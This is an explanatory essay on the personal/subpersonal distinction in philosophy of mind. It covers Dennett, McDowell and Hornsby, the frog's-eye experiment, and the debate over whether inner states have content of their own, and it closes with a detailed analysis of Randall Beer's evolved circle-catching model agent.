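# Personal and subpersonal explanation of artificial agents: do inner computational states have content of their own?

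## What is the difference between explaining an agent and explaining its parts?

Personal and subpersonal explanations are two ways to explain what an agent does. A personal-level explanation refers to the whole agent and its surroundings, including what the agent sees, wants and is trying to do. A subpersonal explanation refers to the parts and inner processes that let the agent do these things. Philosophers first drew the distinction for humans, and some have since applied it to animals and artificial agents. The distinction bears on whether a state inside an agent can be about something in its own right, or whether only the agent as a whole perceives, believes and wants things. This question arises in the study of both brains and neural networks.

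*Beyond persons* (de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, 2007) gives an everyday example. John drives to the supermarket because he wants milk and thinks the shop has some. For most purposes, that is the whole explanation. But if he crashes on the way because he has had a mild stroke, his reasons don't explain the crash. We have to look to his body instead, and the explanation can extend through diet and physiology to genetics, biochemistry and ultimately physics.

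Subpersonal explanations apply to people's successes as well as their failures. Even when John's trip is uneventful, we can explain how he is able to get there by describing how he coordinates eye and hand and how he remembers the way. We can also explain the same drive at the personal level by giving his reasons for going.

### From Ryle to Dennett

The idea of keeping these questions apart owes much to Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked the picture of the mind as a hidden thing that drives the body. Ryle attributed many puzzles about the mind to category mistakes, which treat a thing of one type as if it belonged to another. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees all the buildings and then asks where the university is, as though it were one more building. According to de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, John is related to his brain much as the university is related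 to its buildings. He is made up of his parts but is not the same type of thing as they are, and wondering how he could be conscious is a bit like wondering how a university can make decisions when it is made of stone.

The comparison with a university leaves open how much an account of the parts can explain. A university is not one of its own parts, but it makes many of its decisions through committees, and describing what the committees do explains a good deal about those decisions.

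Daniel Dennett named the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. Once we have said that a woman is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react as she did, we have said all we can in the vocabulary of persons. To explain further, we must turn from people and their sensations to "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Dennett saw forerunners in Ryle and Wittgenstein. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, reads both as holding that explanations of what people do end sooner than philosophers tend to suppose.

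From the early 1960s, some psychologists practised functional analysis, which breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones and assigns each to a component. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model of working memory (1974) is a clear example. It divides a person's ability to follow directions or do sums in her head among three components. A phonological loop stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, a visuo-spatial sketchpad handles images and spatial movement, and a central executive coordinates the other two and separates relevant from irrelevant information. Rehearsing and discriminating are things that people do, but Baddeley and Hitch ascribe them to parts of a person.

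Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, distinguishes two objections to this practice. The mereological fallacy is the misuse of a term that fits only the whole to describe a part, such as calling hydrogen atoms wet because water is wet. The homunculus fallacy is a failure of explanation. If a little decider inside the head explains how a person decides, we need another decider inside the little one, and so on without end. Dennett argued that the regress can be avoided because the inner workers need not be as clever as the person. A team of simpler workers can do the job, each made up of still simpler ones, until the simplest do something that a mechanical description is enough to explain. He also argued that parts of brains behave enough like people who guess or decide to justify extending those words to them.

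The answer about regress is good because a decomposition into ever simpler tasks can reach an end. The answer about words is weaker because it relies on a resemblance. A critic may accept the resemblance and still hold that a part "remembers" only in a sense derived from the person who remembers. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble hold a similar view about content in general.

### Horizontal and vertical explanation

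Drayson argues that the words "personal" and "subpersonal" apply primarily to explanations, though philosophers have also applied them to states, events, facts, processes and mechanisms. She distinguishes horizontal explanations from vertical ones. A horizontal explanation accounts for a particular event by citing what came before it, as when we say that a window broke because someone threw a stone. A vertical explanation accounts for a feature or capacity of a thing by citing its components, as when we say that glass shatters as it does because of its molecular structure. Everyday psychology is horizontal, since it explains an action by the beliefs and desires that led up to it. Subpersonal psychology is vertical, since it explains a capacity, such as judging depth, by what the components of the visual system contribute.

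John's stroke does not fit this scheme well. The stroke preceded and caused the crash, so the explanation is horizontal, but it concerns John's blood vessels and brain rather than anything he thought or wanted. It is also not subpersonal in Drayson's sense, which requires a psychological explanation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble use "subpersonal" more broadly, for explanations that cite the physical or computational conditions that let an agent deal with its environment, or the breakdown of those conditions. This broader use is harmless if readers remember that it covers neurons and chemistry as well as components that psychologists describe in cognitive terms.

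Drayson's more important point is that the existence of two kinds of explanation does not imply that there are two kinds of state for them to describe. The content of a state is what it is about or represents as true; the content of John's belief is that the supermarket has milk. A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content, as a pattern of activity in John's brain might carry this one. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner representation with that same content. If he was right, "John's belief" and the cognitive scientist's name for the inner representation refer to the same state, and there is no division between personal and subpersonal states. Other philosophers think that believing is a relation between a person and a proposition, and that no inner item need correspond to it. Someone can use both kinds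 of explanation without taking a side. The distinction by itself therefore cannot tell us whether inner states have content of their own, though it helps us avoid confusing the person with the part when we ask.

### Three distinctions that resemble it

Much of the confusion in the literature comes from conflating the personal/subpersonal distinction with a similar one. The most influential version comes from philosophers associated with the Pittsburgh school, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby. They adopted Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between the space of reasons, where we show that a thought or an action is as it rationally ought to be, and a space of causes, where we explain events by natural laws. On their reading, Dennett's personal level belongs to the space of reasons and his subpersonal level to the space of causes. Drayson's survey *The personal/subpersonal distinction* sets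 out how far this departs from the original. Dennett wanted to show that the same style of psychological explanation applies to persons and to their parts, whereas the Pittsburgh reading treats personal and subpersonal explanation as different in kind. It also confines the personal level to beliefs, desires and other states that can serve as reasons, although Dennett's own example was pain, and it denies that subpersonal explanation is psychology at all.

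Hornsby argues that her reading is the better philosophy. She needs more than a distinction between wholes and parts, because a gas also has parts, and the kinetic theory of its molecules explains again what the gas laws explain. She argues that no account of a person's parts will do the same for our explanations of what the person does. When we describe only nerves and muscles, we leave out the person who acted, and there is no longer any point in asking why she did it.

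Hornsby's main argument starts from Descartes's view that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the middle of the brain. If the soul raises a hand directly, it has the power to move things at a distance. If it works through the gland, it must know how movements of the gland affect the hand, and nobody knows this when raising a hand. Hornsby then applies the same dilemma to physicalists who identify a person's trying to raise her hand with an event in the brain. A small piece of brain does not move the hand directly, and it does not know how to move it indirectly. She concludes that we can see the mind's influence on action only where there is a person who wants things and can move.

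A physicalist will reply that no single part of the brain is supposed to know anything, and that the capacity to raise a hand belongs to many parts working together. Hornsby anticipates this and answers that an account that leaves out the person still lacks whatever made the action intelligible. She seems right if making an action intelligible means showing the person's reasons for it. The parts could still explain the capacity, though, and Hornsby does not deny this. She assigns to subpersonal psychology the question of what about our brains lets us move our arms, recognise faces or calculate.

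McDowell marks this division of labour by distinguishing enabling conditions from constitutive ones. An enabling condition makes a capacity possible without being what the capacity consists in. John could not buy milk without a working motor cortex, but buying milk does not consist in having one. A constitutive condition is part of what the capacity consists in, as someone's selling is part of what it is for John to buy. The Pittsburgh philosophers hold that subpersonal facts are only enabling conditions for thought and action. Drayson objects that the distinction does not itself establish this independence of the personal level, which needs a separate argument. Hornsby's discussion of Descartes supports Drayson's point, since it provides such an argument. Hornsby would answer that the distinction was never separate from this doctrine of independence, and that Dennett gave up the doctrine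 in the 1970s when he began to treat persons, their subsystems and even thermostats from the same stance. Elton (2000) sees less of a change, and maintains in *Consciousness* that Dennett's work is best understood as keeping a sharp line between the personal and the subpersonal.

The distinction between personal and subpersonal also differs from the distinction between conscious and unconscious. When a psychoanalyst says that a man forgot an appointment because he unconsciously wished to avoid it, she gives an ordinary explanation by wishes, and the wish is the man's whether or not he is aware of it. A subpersonal theory, meanwhile, may include conscious states. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because parts of a person often have information that the person lacks. Dennett observed, for example, that some levels of the visual system must have access to changes in the inner ear and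 to rapid eye movements, although we do not.

The third related distinction has done the most to confuse the vocabulary. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) separates beliefs from other inner states that help to produce them. We have conscious access to our beliefs, and beliefs combine freely with one another in inference. Subdoxastic states (from the Greek for belief) have neither feature. Standard examples are the grammatical rules that a child's language system stores, and the early stages of vision that turn differences in light intensity into information about edges. A linguist may believe that if English has a certain rule, then some further claim is true. Even if her own language system contains the rule, she will not draw the conclusion from it, because the stored rule does not feed into her reasoning. Stich noted that people sort such cases readily and consistently before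 they have any theory, which is some evidence that the difference is real.

This distinction, however, is between kinds of inner state, and subpersonal theories include both kinds. Stich assumed that when we talk about a belief in everyday life, we are referring to a state of a cognitive subsystem. Later writers began to say "subpersonal state" where Stich would have said "subdoxastic", so the phrase now sometimes means any state that a subpersonal theory posits and sometimes only those that everyday explanations never mention. Drayson finds this ambiguity in an argument by José Bermúdez, who describes Fodor's theory as a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation, and concludes that the theory cannot explain how we evaluate our own thoughts. The conclusion does not follow, because his premises are true on different readings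 of "subpersonal".

### Agents that are not persons

If personal-level explanation is explanation by reasons, it seems not to apply to animals and machines. Hornsby leans towards the view that describing their mechanisms is enough. She allows for a distinction between an animal and its parts, but expects it to serve a different purpose if we do not explain what animals do by their beliefs and intentions. McDowell discusses the frog, whose visual system was the subject of a famous 1959 paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". He argues that we need a "froggy/sub-froggy" distinction too, because a theory of how signals travel between parts of a frog leaves out the frog itself, for which a passing speck is something to eat. In his view, the distinction depends on the creature's ability to inhabit its environment competently, and does not require an ability to give reasons.

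De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble extend this further to agents that exist only in a computer simulation. They regard the word "person" in "personal" as a historical accident and speak of the agent level instead. An agent-level explanation explains what a whole agent does by its interactions with its environment, and it counts as personal-level when the agent is a person. They use "subpersonal" for the inner workings of any agent, including frogs and programs. For example, birds fly south because they are migrating to a warmer climate, and a simulated agent moves left because it evolved to catch circles and a circle is falling on that side. Neither explanation attributes reasons to the agent, but both mention something outside the agent that matters to it.

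Their position depends mostly on that last feature and is a form of externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on the agent's environment. If John had grown up where a different white liquid was called milk, his thoughts on the way to the shop would have been about that liquid, even if everything in his head were arranged the same way. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble add that the environment is constitutive of what an agent perceives and does, rather than merely a cause of it.

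They say that resulting from an adaptive evolutionary process is enough to make something an agent. They leave open whether it is also necessary, and so whether a thermostat, which somebody designed, is an agent. A neural network that gets its behaviour from training falls somewhere between evolved and designed things, and to classify it one would first have to decide whether training resembles evolution in the relevant respect.

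## Why would inner states borrow their content from the agent and its environment?

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble hold the externalist view that an agent's perceiving consists partly in its relation to its environment. If so, an inner state cannot have content merely because of its structure or its effects on neighbouring states. They conclude that such a state only borrows its content from the agent and its environment. For example, a pattern of activity in a frog's optic nerve is about a fly, if it is about anything, because it helps the frog to catch flies.

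De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble criticize a line of thought that they find in Dennett's work of the late 1970s and in David Marr's theory of vision. It starts from the truth that an agent can perceive things only because it has a complicated inner structure. We then describe states of that structure as having content, perhaps only as a figure of speech. Because these states are easier to study than the agent's dealings with the world, we are tempted to think that a good account of them would tell us all we need to know about perception and thought. According to de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, anyone who thinks this has forgotten why we ascribed content to the inner states in the first place. An inner structure considered by itself also has no connection to anything outside it, so treating it as a complete explanation makes it a mystery how the agent perceives the world at all.

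### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and three conclusions:

1. We ascribe content to an inner state only because the state is an enabling condition of the agent's dealings with its environment.
2. We need agent-level concepts to pick out the features of the environment that those dealings involve, because a feature is relevant only if it matters to the agent as a whole.
3. A reduction of agent-level concepts to inner mechanism must explain those concepts without relying on them.
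4. Therefore, explanations of the agent's inner workings cannot do without agent-level concepts (from 1 and 2).
5. Therefore, a reduction of agent-level concepts to inner mechanism would be circular (from 3 and 4).
6. Therefore, the content of an inner state is an abstraction from content that belongs to the agent (from 1 and 2).

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble leave the third premise unstated, since it only spells out what a reduction is. They regard the second premise as close to a truism. For example, someone has to notice that a simulated agent catches circles before anyone can investigate how it does so.

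De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble claim that agent-level explanations do not reduce to subagent ones, and that subagent explanations use agent-level concepts that we cannot remove. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A follower of Hornsby might accept only the first, holding that no account of nerves and muscles will ever give a person's reasons, but that physiologists can describe nerves and muscles without mentioning a person. Another philosopher might accept only the second, holding that physiologists need the concept of food, but that chemistry and metabolism are enough to define it. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble infer the first claim from the second, whereas Ryle and Donald Davidson had argued for irreducibility from the special character of reasons.

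### The frog and its parts

The argument owes much to McDowell's "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), reprinted in his collection *Mind, Value, and Reality* and in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). McDowell's main example comes from an experiment on frogs.

Physiologists had previously shone small spots of light on the frog's eye and found nerve fibres that respond when a light comes on, when it goes off, or at both moments. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) instead used magnets to move objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye, while they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They chose the objects with the frog's life in mind, and included things it would eat and things it would flee, as well as geometrical figures. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does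 not move, but it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. Three respond respectively to sharp contrasts, moving edges and dimming. The fourth, the net convexity detectors, responds to a small dark object with a curved outline that moves into the fibre's field of view. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, but they responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. When the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They concluded that the eye sends the brain signals that are already highly organised and interpreted, rather than something like a copy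 of the pattern of light, as earlier researchers had assumed.

The title of their paper describes an eye telling something to a brain, but Dennett preferred to speak of what the eye tells the frog. McDowell defends the original wording, in which the eye tells the part of the frog that controls movement that there is a bug-like object at a certain place. Since such a theory leaves out the frog itself, he asks how the frog is supposed to "get into the act".

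One answer would be that the frog has access to some of the messages that pass between its parts. Dennett had proposed something similar for people, taking their conscious experience to be a selection from the contents that their subpersonal systems process. McDowell finds this ludicrous for frogs. A frog's eyes give it access to its surroundings, not to its own interior, and he sees no reason to think that people are different. When we look at a sleeping cat, we can think that *that* cat is asleep because the cat is in front of us. An inner message could at most report that some cat of a certain description is asleep at a certain place. This is a different thought, because any cat that fitted the description would make it true.

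McDowell's answer is that the environment tells the frog things, by making features of itself apparent to a creature with eyes like a frog's. This is also a metaphor, but he thinks it has a literal truth behind it, since the frog really does become informed about its surroundings. He finds no such truth behind the metaphor of the eye talking to the brain. Borrowing a phrase from Dennett, he calls the brain a syntactic engine, because its operations depend only on the structure of its signals, which mean nothing to it. An animal is a semantic engine, because it learns facts about its surroundings. We can still usefully describe the brain *as if* it understood its signals, and nobody knows how else to explain why its activity produces behaviour that suits the animal's surroundings. The physiological facts also limit which such descriptions we may give.

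These "as if" descriptions help to identify enabling conditions, which make it possible for a frog to be in touch with its surroundings. McDowell warns against using them to say what being in touch consists in. If an animal's genuine grasp of its environment consisted in content that its inner states have only "as if", that grasp would be doubtful too. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble restate this distinction as one between "why" and "how" questions, which are not McDowell's terms. We can answer why the frog stuck out its tongue by saying that it wanted to catch what it saw as a fly, but a diagram of its neural circuits is the right kind of answer to how the visual input led to that movement.

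McDowell's warning has force only if inner content is "as if" content, which representationalists such as Fodor deny. Fodor agrees that the brain's operations depend on the structure of its states, but he thinks those states also have content, and nothing about syntactic engines rules this out. A vending machine sorts coins by size and weight, yet the coins still have a value. McDowell would reply that a brain would run in the same way whatever lay beyond its inputs, so whatever its signals signify, they signify it to the animal and not to the brain. But a state may be about a fly without being about a fly *for* the brain, just as a coin has a value that means nothing to the coin. The point about syntax therefore cannot settle whether inner states have content, and the representationalist still has to explain what gives them that content.

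The frog also shows how findings about inner workings can correct what we say about an agent. Casual observation suggests that frogs see bugs. McDowell points out that the frog's visual system simply reacts to small moving specks, so we should say instead that the frog learns of a bug-like object. (Even "small moving specks" is slightly too broad, since the convexity detectors hardly respond to objects lighter than their background.) This correction doesn't show that the content of the frog's perception derives from the content of its nerve signals. The recordings are evidence about what frogs can tell apart, and evidence for a fact need not be what the fact consists in. Someone who watched whole frogs carefully could have made the same correction, since Lettvin and colleagues also report that a bit of dangled meat, or any other small moving object, easily fools a frog.

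### Marr and Gibson

McDowell uses the same distinction to explain a dispute in the science of vision. Marr's *Vision* (1982) treats seeing as the process of working out from images what is in the world and where it is. This process builds a series of representations. The first ones represent features of the light that falls on the retina, a later one represents physical properties of visible surfaces, and the last describes objects independently of the viewer's position.

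The psychologist James J. Gibson held that perceiving is something a whole animal does by moving about and looking around. As the animal moves, the pattern of light reaching its eyes changes in regular ways. When it approaches an obstacle, for instance, the flow of the pattern carries information about how soon they will collide. As Noë and Thompson explain, Gibson thought animals are sensitive to such regularities and can therefore pick up facts about their surroundings directly, without reconstructing them from poor images.

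Marr regarded Gibson as a precursor who had badly underestimated how hard it is to extract this information. Dennett complained that Gibson had turned the visual system into "a hunk of wonder tissue". McDowell thinks both critics took Gibson to be answering Marr's question. Marr asked what processing enables an animal to see, while Gibson asked what seeing is for the animal and answered that it is a way of taking in information about the environment, so both can be right. McDowell admits that Gibson himself sometimes seemed to deny that sensory systems process information at all, so the misreading was partly Gibson's fault.

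Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised an objection that is harder to answer. They argued that an animal's only contact with the world is the stimulation of its sensory receptors, so everything beyond that must be inference. McDowell would accept this as a description of the nervous system, but he denies that it describes the animal, which lives among the things it sees. This is a fair answer to the charge that Gibson believed in magic. It won't persuade someone who thinks an animal's contact with the world is nothing more than its nervous system's contact with the world, since that is the point in dispute.

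Marr's theory offers some support for the claim that subagent explanations use agent-level concepts. He distinguished the task a visual system performs from the algorithm and machinery that perform it, and he referred to things in the world and their locations when he stated the task. We could not tell from an account of the algorithm alone that it was an account of seeing.

### Agents without reasons or language

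De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble think that philosophers who tie the personal level to reasons conflate the distinction between reasons and mechanisms with the distinction between a whole agent and its parts. Perhaps only rational beings need to be explained in terms of reasons, but a frog still differs from its parts, since it is the frog and not its retina that catches flies and escapes from enemies.

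De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's argument requires an agent for which some features of the environment matter, and inner workings that help it deal with those features. Its premises don't involve reasons or language. They consider a challenge from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984), which describes imaginary machines that seem to call for a psychological description despite their extremely simple inner structure. If that appearance is misleading for these machines, perhaps it is misleading for us too. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble reply that even the simplest agents deserve an explanation in terms of function and environment, and that personal explanations take over as agents become more complex. They accept that we might describe a simple machine too generously, but deny that the right description would therefore mention only its parts.

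For a scientific precedent, they turn to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. His 1963 paper on the aims and methods of ethology defined the field as the biological study of behaviour and set out four kinds of question about it. According to Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010), three of them came from Julian Huxley and Tinbergen added the question of development. Applied to the frog's leap at a fly, the questions are as follows:

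- Mechanism: which nerves and muscles produce the leap?
- Ontogeny: how does the ability develop as the frog grows?
- Phylogeny: how did the behaviour evolve from that of the frog's ancestors?
- Function: how does leaping at flies help a frog to survive?

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble match Tinbergen's question of mechanism with subpersonal explanation, and his question of function with something close to their own agent level. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, because Tinbergen asked about the functions of organs and cells as well as whole animals. This causes them some difficulty, since a convexity detector that has a function could perhaps have content on that basis, without borrowing any. They could answer that a nerve fibre's function is what it contributes to the frog's survival and reproduction, so we still have to mention the frog to say what the fibre is for.

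Tinbergen gives less help with irreducibility. He defended questions about function mainly by pointing to the good research they had produced, and, as Taborsky (2014) notes, he called his classification pragmatic rather than logical. Taborsky also argues that the four questions are not really separate. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble know that Tinbergen's case was practical, and they offer their own argument to supply the philosophical support it lacked, so that support depends on how strong their argument is.

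### Finding a mechanism and fixing its content

We often need one concept to discover something that does not depend on it. Physicists had to understand temperature before they could ask how it relates to molecules. Once they had the kinetic theory, they could state the average energy of a gas's molecules without mentioning temperature, and nobody thinks the reduction is circular because they started from temperature. Perhaps agent-level concepts likewise guide scientists to mechanisms that can be described without them.

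The frog experiment seems to fit this description. Thinking about what frogs eat helped Lettvin and colleagues discover fibres whose behaviour spots of light would probably not have revealed. But they report their results in terms of the size, curvature, darkness and movement of objects, so a reader who didn't know that frogs eat flies could still repeat the measurements and confirm them.

A thought experiment in *Beyond persons* has the same limitation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble argue that it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to understand what the circle-catching agent's complexity was for from its equations alone. But this is a difficulty in our understanding of the agent. They also quote Davidson's warning that one field can affect another without amounting to knowledge of it. They use it to argue that knowledge of mechanisms is not yet knowledge of agents, but it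 applies equally to taking knowledge of agents as knowledge of mechanisms.

Their best reply is to separate the question of how a mechanism works from the question of what its states are about. When a convexity detector fires in a frog at a pond, there is a small dark patch on the retina, a small dark object in front of the eye and, usually, a fly. All of these help explain why the detector fires. We can't learn from recordings which of them the firing is about, since the detector fires in the same way whichever answer we give. The frog's way of life gives us a reason to choose the object over the patch, because the object is what the frog has to catch. We still need this reason after the experiment is over. Content is unlike the energy of molecules in this respect, since we can specify that energy completely by describing the molecules.

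This reply seems right about content, but it gives up de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's claim that subagent explanations in general need agent-level concepts. An account of how the fibre fires can apparently do without them. We need them when we say that the firing is about something, or that it is part of how a frog catches its food. The reply also leaves open whether the content must depend on the agent. Theories that ground content in biological function appeal to evolutionary history and assign content directly to inner states. A representationalist can therefore be an externalist, holding that a state is inside the head while its content depends on what lies outside.

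### Enabling a capacity and making it up

Some philosophers think the first premise understates the role of inner states by treating them as enabling conditions. Colombo argues in *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012), against Hornsby and McDowell, that facts about subpersonal states can be constitutively relevant to what persons do and can inform our explanations of it. Philosophers of neuroscience now often use "constitutive" in this way. Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) begins from Carl Craver's influential view that explanations in neuroscience are constitutive, and that good ones describe exactly those components, activities and forms of organisation that are relevant to the phenomenon. By this standard, the convexity detectors may well be part of the frog's fly-catching in a way that its blood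 supply is not.

McDowell can accept much of this, because he uses the word differently. Being a chair does not consist in being wooden, even if a particular chair is made entirely of wood. Similarly, the firing of certain fibres may be part of what makes up a frog's seeing a fly on a given occasion, but seeing a fly does not consist in that firing, since animals with quite different eyes see flies too. The argument about borrowed content can survive this concession. Its first premise is that inner states have content because of what they contribute to the agent's dealings with the world, and a working part contributes at least as much as a background condition. But the concession makes it harder to claim that we can never learn anything about what an agent is doing from facts about its inner mechanisms.

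### Reduction to the whole system

Even if the circularity argument works, it blocks only the reduction of agent-level concepts to *inner* mechanism. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble note that an explanation of behaviour can focus on the agent's machinery, the agent as a whole, or the coupled system of agent and environment, and they mention a long tradition that holds that none of these reduces to another. A reductionist can agree that the inner machinery is not enough and propose reducing agent-level concepts to facts about the brain, body and environment together. That description includes the fly and the energy it provides. The reductionist can pick out the relevant features of the environment as those that affect whether the frog survives and reproduces, without mentioning anything the frog sees or wants.

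Several of De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's remarks suit this proposal. They say that the mind is a very abstract way of describing the interaction between agent and environment, and that knowledge and meaning are features of the coupled system. When they defend the use of simulations, they add that the environment matters only as the sum of its influences on the agent and the agent's influences on it. A full causal description of the coupled system would include all of these influences.

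The equations for a frog in a pond would cover the fly, the ripples and the warmth of the mud in the same terms, without showing which of them matter. To say that the frog is catching a fly, we have to group many different movements by what they achieve and allow for failure. A frog that snaps at meat dangled on a string in a laboratory may have made a mistake, even though its movements obey the equations.

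The reductionist can respond by adding the history of selection to the description. Frogs that snapped at small moving things ate well and left more offspring, and a snap is a mistake when it fails to do what snapping was selected for. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble mention Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains error in evolutionary terms, but they are not convinced that it can replace personal-level explanations. That doubt is reasonable for people, who act for reasons. It is less clear why it should apply to frogs and simulated agents, since de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble themselves explain what a simulated agent does by what it was selected to do. Their case for irreducibility is therefore weakest for the agents they wanted to extend it to.

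Inner states could borrow their content however this dispute is settled. Even if a frog's seeing a fly is nothing more than a complicated fact about its brain, body, pond and ancestry, that fact is about more than the optic nerve, so activity in the nerve may still get its content from the larger system.

### What "borrowed" could mean

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble describe inner content in several ways that are not equivalent. They say that we may ascribe it "even if only metaphorically", that subpersonal explanation inherits it from a wider project of explaining the agent in its environment, and that it is an abstraction from content found only in agents.

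McDowell holds that inner content is metaphorical, so inner states are not really about anything. His view is the most ambitious of the three. He has to explain how a metaphor can be so useful and how evidence can count against it, as the recordings from frogs counted against the idea that their eyes detect bugs as such. He can answer that a description may be strictly false and still be testable against the facts. Physicists treat planets as points while knowing that planets have size, and they can tell a good model of this kind from a bad one. This shows that "as if" content is possible. McDowell relies on the claim that brains are merely syntactic engines to show that inner states have no other kind of content, but that claim does not rule out Fodor's view.

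If inner content is derived, an inner state really does have content because of its role in the agent's life. John's shopping list is about milk only because he uses it as a list, but it really is about milk, and it can be wrong about what he needs. The point about the causes of a nerve fibre's firing supports this reading, provided that the agent's life, and not some narrower fact about the fibre's own history, determines which of those causes the firing represents.

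Calling inner content an abstraction may commit us to less. When we describe a key as the key to the front door, we mention the door, although it isn't part of the key. Similarly, when we describe a nerve signal as being about a fly, we could be describing the frog and its surroundings with most of the detail left out. The first two premises are enough to support this weaker claim, because they concern how and why we ascribe content. But a representationalist could accept this account of our descriptions and still maintain that the state has its content independently of them.

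The derived reading best fits the idea of borrowed content, and it conflicts with a familiar form of representationalism. If an inner state has its content because of what the agent perceives and does, then the agent's perceiving something cannot simply consist in its having an inner state with that content, because each would then depend on the other. A philosopher who accepts this reading can still say that the content in John's head is real and helps to explain how he finds the milk, but she will need some other account of what it is for John to think about milk.

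## What does a fully analysed artificial agent show?

Nobody has followed everything that happens in a frog between the appearance of a fly and the flick of the tongue. The computer scientist Randall Beer avoided this problem by creating an agent small enough to analyse completely. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) describes how it works, and de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble used the agent as their main example. With this agent, we can check claims that, for frogs and people, rest on guesses about what a finished science would look like.

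### Circles, diamonds and fourteen neurons

The agent is a disc, 30 units across, that slides left and right along the bottom of a simulated two-dimensional world. Objects fall towards it one at a time at a constant speed, starting up to 50 units to either side. Some are circles 30 units wide. The others are diamonds with sides of 30 units, about 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. A good agent ends up underneath the circles and far from the diamonds.

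Seven range sensors fan upwards from the agent over 30 degrees. A sensor gives no signal if nothing is within range, and its signal grows as an object gets closer. Each sensor feeds one sensory neuron, and the seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons. The interneurons connect to one another and drive two motor neurons, which push the agent in opposite directions. Its speed is proportional to the difference between the two pushes. The left half of the network mirrors the right half.

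Each neuron follows an equation of this form:

τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

- sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state changes.
- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds.
- −sᵢ draws the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it.
- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. A positive value excites neuron i and a negative value inhibits it. The sign Σⱼ adds up these contributions.
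- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into an output between 0 and 1.
- θⱼ is a bias, which sets how easily neuron j becomes active, and gⱼ is a gain, which sets how steeply its output rises.
- Iᵢ is input from outside the network. In this agent only the sensory neurons receive any.

Because states take time to change, what a neuron does at any moment depends on its recent past as well as its current input.

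Beer set the connection strengths, biases, time constants and sensory gain with a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidates and makes varied copies of those that do well. Each candidate faced 24 falling objects. It scored 1 − |d| for a circle and |d| for a diamond, where d is the horizontal distance (presumably rescaled so that it never exceeds 1) between the centres of the agent and the object when the object reached the agent's height. Beer ran fourteen experiments with minor variations, and seven produced agents that averaged above 90%. He analysed the best agent, which scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

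### How the agent tells the shapes apart

Beer first studied the agent from the outside, as a psychologist might study an animal. When an object appears, the agent moves to centre it, whatever its shape, and then sweeps from side to side beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent settles beneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent stops sweeping and moves well away. The agent's seven sensors give a very coarse picture, so Beer thinks the sweeping probably magnifies the small differences between the shapes.

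Beer then tested the agent on objects it had not met during evolution, starting with shapes that change by degrees from a circle into a diamond. The agent caught them up to about three tenths of the way and mostly avoided them after that. Its responses to neighbouring shapes also differed most near this boundary. These are the two marks of categorical perception, in which a perceiver sorts a continuous range into classes, as people do with speech sounds. To find the cue, he added and removed corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner that pointed down at the agent made almost no difference. The agent relied mainly on width, with the boundary at about 33 units. Oddly, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, although these are nearly as wide as a diamond.

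Beer also tested when the agent decides whether to catch the falling object. He swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different points in the fall, reasoning that an agent that had already committed itself would ignore the swap. The agent might be committed to catching the object during one sweep but open to changing course during the next, and its commitment became final only when the movement was nearly over. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a decision that comes before the behaviour expressing it.

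Beer next treated the agent and the falling object as one system. Sixteen equations describe it, fourteen for the neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent. When Beer plotted the system's course over many trials, the paths for objects starting on the left and on the right formed two bundles that wound around each other. The agent caught an object when the bundles met at the centre line. Widening the object unwound the bundles, so that they met at an earlier crossing, which explained the catches at 40 units. The unwinding also implied that the agent would start catching objects again at two more ranges of width, both beyond that of any diamond in the evolutionary trials. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both ranges.

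To explain where the bundles come from, Beer worked out how fast the agent would end up moving if an object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. At some points it would move towards the object, at others it would move away, and in a central region it would stop. A moving agent lags behind these values because its neurons take time to respond, so it overshoots and turns back, which produces the sweeps. Eventually the lag is too small to carry a circle back out of the central region, so it stays there. A diamond is wider, so the regions that make the agent move away are larger and take effect earlier. Shortening the interneurons' time constants removes much of the lag, and the agent then discriminates far less well.

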